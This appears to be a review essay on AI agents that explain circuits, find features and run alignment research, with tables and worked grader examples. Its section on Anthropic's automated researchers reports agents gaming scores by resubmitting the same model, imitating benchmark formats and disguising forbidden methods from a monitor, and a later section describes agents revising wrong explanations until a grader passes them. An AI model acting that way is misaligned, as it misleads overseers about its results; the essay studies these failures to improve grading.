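The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 experiments or other tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups that seemed to do the same job.

### Agreement with the experts

Haklay and colleagues tried the agent on six circuits that people had already explained. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to the closest published explanation. The agent did fairly well, but so did a much simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single step. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the test couldn't detect what they added.

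The team found several reasons to distrust the test, one being that some of the published answers are doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in a small model as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the team checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published answer.

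Claude also knew some of the answers beforehand. When the team asked about the indirect-object circuit without providing experimental results, Claude listed the circuit's heads and what each one does from memory, though it had never mentioned recognising the circuit while analysing it. GPT-5 remembered the circuit too. For a less famous circuit, Claude guessed something close to the published explanation from the task alone.

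To see how much the agent relied on evidence, the team mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were shuffled, and then it fell sharply. An agent that only remembered the answer would have done just as well on pure noise, so memory can't fully explain the accuracy. At lower noise levels, accuracy may have held up because the agent remembered the answer or because enough of the real pattern was still visible.

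Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The team swapped the weights of every pair of heads in a circuit and used the change in output as the distance between the two heads. If the agent grouped the heads well, heads in the same group should be close together. Suppose a head's average distance is 0.2 to the others in its group and 0.5 to the nearest other group. Its score is the difference divided by the larger number, or (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6. The best possible score is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

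| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Averaged over many runs, the agent and the single-pass system both did better than random grouping on all five circuits, but on three of them they were well behind the experts' original papers. The earlier comparison had made the agent look closer to the experts.

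The new test is easy to repeat, so a team could run the agent many times and keep the most coherent grouping. But the test scores only the grouping, so an agent could correctly put all the name movers together, wrongly describe them as heads that attend to the previous word, and get the same score as one that described them correctly. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

### Circuits with a known answer

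Another way to avoid the problem is to use circuits whose explanation is known in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers from InterpBench. InterpBench's designers trained each one to carry out a short program, such as sorting a list or counting a letter, so the program shows what every component should do. The 84 circuits have 163 components in total. Few of them appear in the literature, so an agent has little to remember about them.

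For each component, the team's agent makes observations, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by changing something inside the network. If the test fails, the agent can try another hypothesis, up to three in total. It then gives the component one of five labels, describes its role and says what the whole circuit does. Two AI judges compared the descriptions with the known answers, and the team kept the lower of their scores.

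| Model running the agent | Correct label | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest part, since an agent that always chose the most common label would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions better show whether the agent understood the component, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

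The agents were good at forming hypotheses that fit their observations. In a sample of 17 components, people judged nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models to be fully supported by the observations. The agents were worse at testing their hypotheses. In one circuit that flagged spam words, an agent claimed that a component combined information from earlier words, then planned an experiment that didn't test this claim. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of simple programming mistakes. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were weaker. Better software tools would probably fix many of the coding errors without any new ideas about interpretability.

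An agent can also get the right answer without testing anything. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent running on the same Claude model, without telling it which steps to follow. It identified the task about 77% of the time, the same rate as the team's own agent. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in four it guessed from example inputs and outputs without loading it. Grading only the final answer doesn't distinguish between these three approaches.

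The team also tried the agents on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. People judged Claude's descriptions correct for eight of the ten components and GPT-5.4's for six. Gemini had the best description score on the small networks, but here it got one component right and seven wrong. It often assumed a component caused the answer because its activity was related to the answer. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the result is a reason for caution about agents that have passed only the artificial test.

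### An agent that looks for features

Both of those agents start with a list of components to explain. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that also finds the components itself. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, it runs prompts in Spanish and other languages through the model and looks for SAE latents that are much more active on the Spanish prompts. An AI judge discards most of the candidates. The agent then writes a description of a remaining latent, writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and revises the description when the predictions fail.

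This sometimes helps a lot. An ordinary automatic label described one latent as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four of the agent's revisions mentioned that the text was also in informal French. The method also works on neurons, and it found some of the same ones that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand in their sparse models.

The evidence that revision generally improves descriptions is much weaker than it looks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original description of each latent with up to four revisions, using seven measures, and counted how often any revision came first. With Gemini 2.5 Pro running the agent, a revision came first for 79% of latents. But if all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 83% on 60 latents, which is 50 latents compared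 with the 48 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini reached only 64%, and its original descriptions came first more often than any single revision. The revisions often resemble one another, so 80% is only a rough benchmark. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on text that neither the agent nor its judge had used.

The agent can write its own prompts, but its search needs them labelled by group, such as Spanish or another language. It is therefore useful for finding where a model represents a known concept, but not yet much help in discovering one that nobody has thought of.

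### Ten problems with a score

Research agents have had more impressive results on problems whose solutions can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the full paper on Anthropic's August 2026 study, describes agents that tried to fix ten failings in small language models. The study isn't about interpretability, but it shows what AI labour can do when the goal is easy to measure.

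For each failing, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result a method closed, using the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. For example, closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives a geometric mean of 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. A method scored zero overall if there was any benchmark it didn't improve.

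The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failing, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failings, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because when agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

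The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five cost roughly $130 for that time, not counting the graphics processors, while one person's full eight hours cost $1,200. But the comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results.

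In Anthropic's headline comparison for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so the best human proposal must have closed well over half of the gap.

Choosing the best of 150 results also inflates the agents' score. Suppose all 150 methods actually close 50% of the gap, and the measurements are typically off by about five percentage points. The highest measurement would then be about 63%, just by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They treat the human comparison as evidence that people should choose what to measure, agents should find promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

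The agents mostly improved existing ideas. For flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help, in a comparison of 30 runs with and 30 without. When the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents produced a much better method for one failing and a worse one for another, as measured in simulated conversations. So compute and AI labour made a lot of progress here without a conceptual breakthrough, but on problems where people had already worked out what to measure and published good starting points. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, also reports that agents outperformed people on a scored problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

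Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its failing, and none became a method that the team reported. But the monitor may have missed other attempts, and it ran on the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

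### Two questions without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems with no score to improve. The team took the main questions from two research papers that weren't yet public, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personas. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving a different kind of data from before. This wasn't an interpretability study either, although the second agent looked for warning signs inside the model.

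Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI use and extra money for GPUs. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but the agents did all the engineering needed for the research. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

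The authors rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Both had more than half of their AI budget left at the end, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have helped.

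The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same problems. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The agents may also have had too little time, since the original researchers worked for months. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They have released the reviews for others to check and plan to test newer models. The results are weak evidence about what AGI could do, but they suggest that agents can be good at running experiments well before they are good at deciding which ones matter.

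Interpretability contains both kinds of problem. An agent that speeds up circuit search on networks with known circuits can measure its progress, much as Anthropic's agents did. An agent deciding whether a circuit is the right thing to look for is more like the agents in the second study. Some of that work may be conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, which people can judge only by argument.

### What a formal checker changes

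Mathematics shows what AI can do when a computer can check the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced from about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI accepts that some of the results without a Lean version could contain problems. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. By contrast, all ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, came with a Lean proof. Lean removes most of the work of looking for mistakes in the argument,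 however many proofs the model produces. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, and Lean doesn't show whether a result is new or important.

Most interpretability claims have no equivalent formal check. To check formally that a head attends to the previous word, researchers would first have to agree on how often it must do so and on which texts. They might disagree about whether the head that did so 42% of the time qualifies.

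### Why the grader matters

When correct explanations are rare, even a grader that makes few mistakes can approve more wrong explanations than correct ones, just as a neuron monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 explanations and 1% of them are correct. The grader approves all ten correct explanations and 5% of the 990 wrong ones, which is about 50. Only ten of the roughly 60 explanations it approves are correct. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. All the figures are hypothetical.

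| Case | Accepted | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | about 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Agent submits 10,000 explanations | about 595 | 100 | 17% |
| Agent is right 10% of the time | 145 | 100 | 69% |
| Grader passes only 0.5% of wrong explanations | about 15 | 10 | 67% |

If agents do ten times as much of the same work, they produce ten times as many explanations of both kinds, correct ones and wrong ones that look correct. Making either the agent or the grader ten times better helps far more.

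Even the imperfect grader in the starting case could save people a lot of time by making a shortlist. If a person needs three hours to check an explanation properly, checking a shortlist of 60 takes 180 hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 3,000. The grader's errors become a problem under full automation, because nobody would check the shortlist.

More compute can even make matters worse if the agent keeps revising a wrong explanation until it passes. If each wrong version has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. The agents in Anthropic's study that resubmitted the same model were exploiting this kind of luck. An agent that learns what the grader accepts could get wrong explanations passed more often than chance would allow.

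### How to improve the grader

A natural first step is to measure how often the grader is wrong. A team could test it on circuits with known answers, and could also mix deliberately false explanations in with the real ones. Khan and colleagues compared their AI judges with people on a small sample. Agreement was 0.76 for descriptions and 0.80 for tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good, but the judges may not do as well on explanations from an agent trained to get high scores from them.

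A second, different test can remove many of the remaining errors. In the illustrative case, if another grader also passed 5% of wrong explanations and its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, only two or three wrong explanations would remain alongside the ten correct ones. If the second grader passed half of the wrong explanations that the first had passed, about 25 would remain. Two language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes, so it is safer to combine an AI judge with a test that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, such as interventions on the network or Haklay and colleagues' exchange of weights. Another option is to reward explanations for their usefulness on other tasks, as proposed in the automation case study.

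Graders could also check how an agent reached its answer. They could reject any explanation the agent never tested by intervention, which would have excluded about half of Claude Code's answers. They could repeat the analysis with shuffled results, as Haklay and colleagues did, and distrust an agent that gives the same explanation. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method before seeing its results, to prevent justifications invented afterwards, and kept one benchmark hidden. An interpretability team could do the same with predictions about new prompts, and limit how many versions of an explanation an agent can submit.

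Open-ended research is harder to grade, and criticism may not be enough to improve it. Kirgis and colleagues had an AI reviewer read their agents' drafts, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Testing whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research would require giving it good papers too.

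The agents also made poor use of the criticism. They needed a different approach, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable reviewer could lead to quick progress if developers trained agents on its judgments. Compute could then improve the choice of ideas as well as the experiments, but only if the reviewer can tell an unfamiliar good idea from a bad one.
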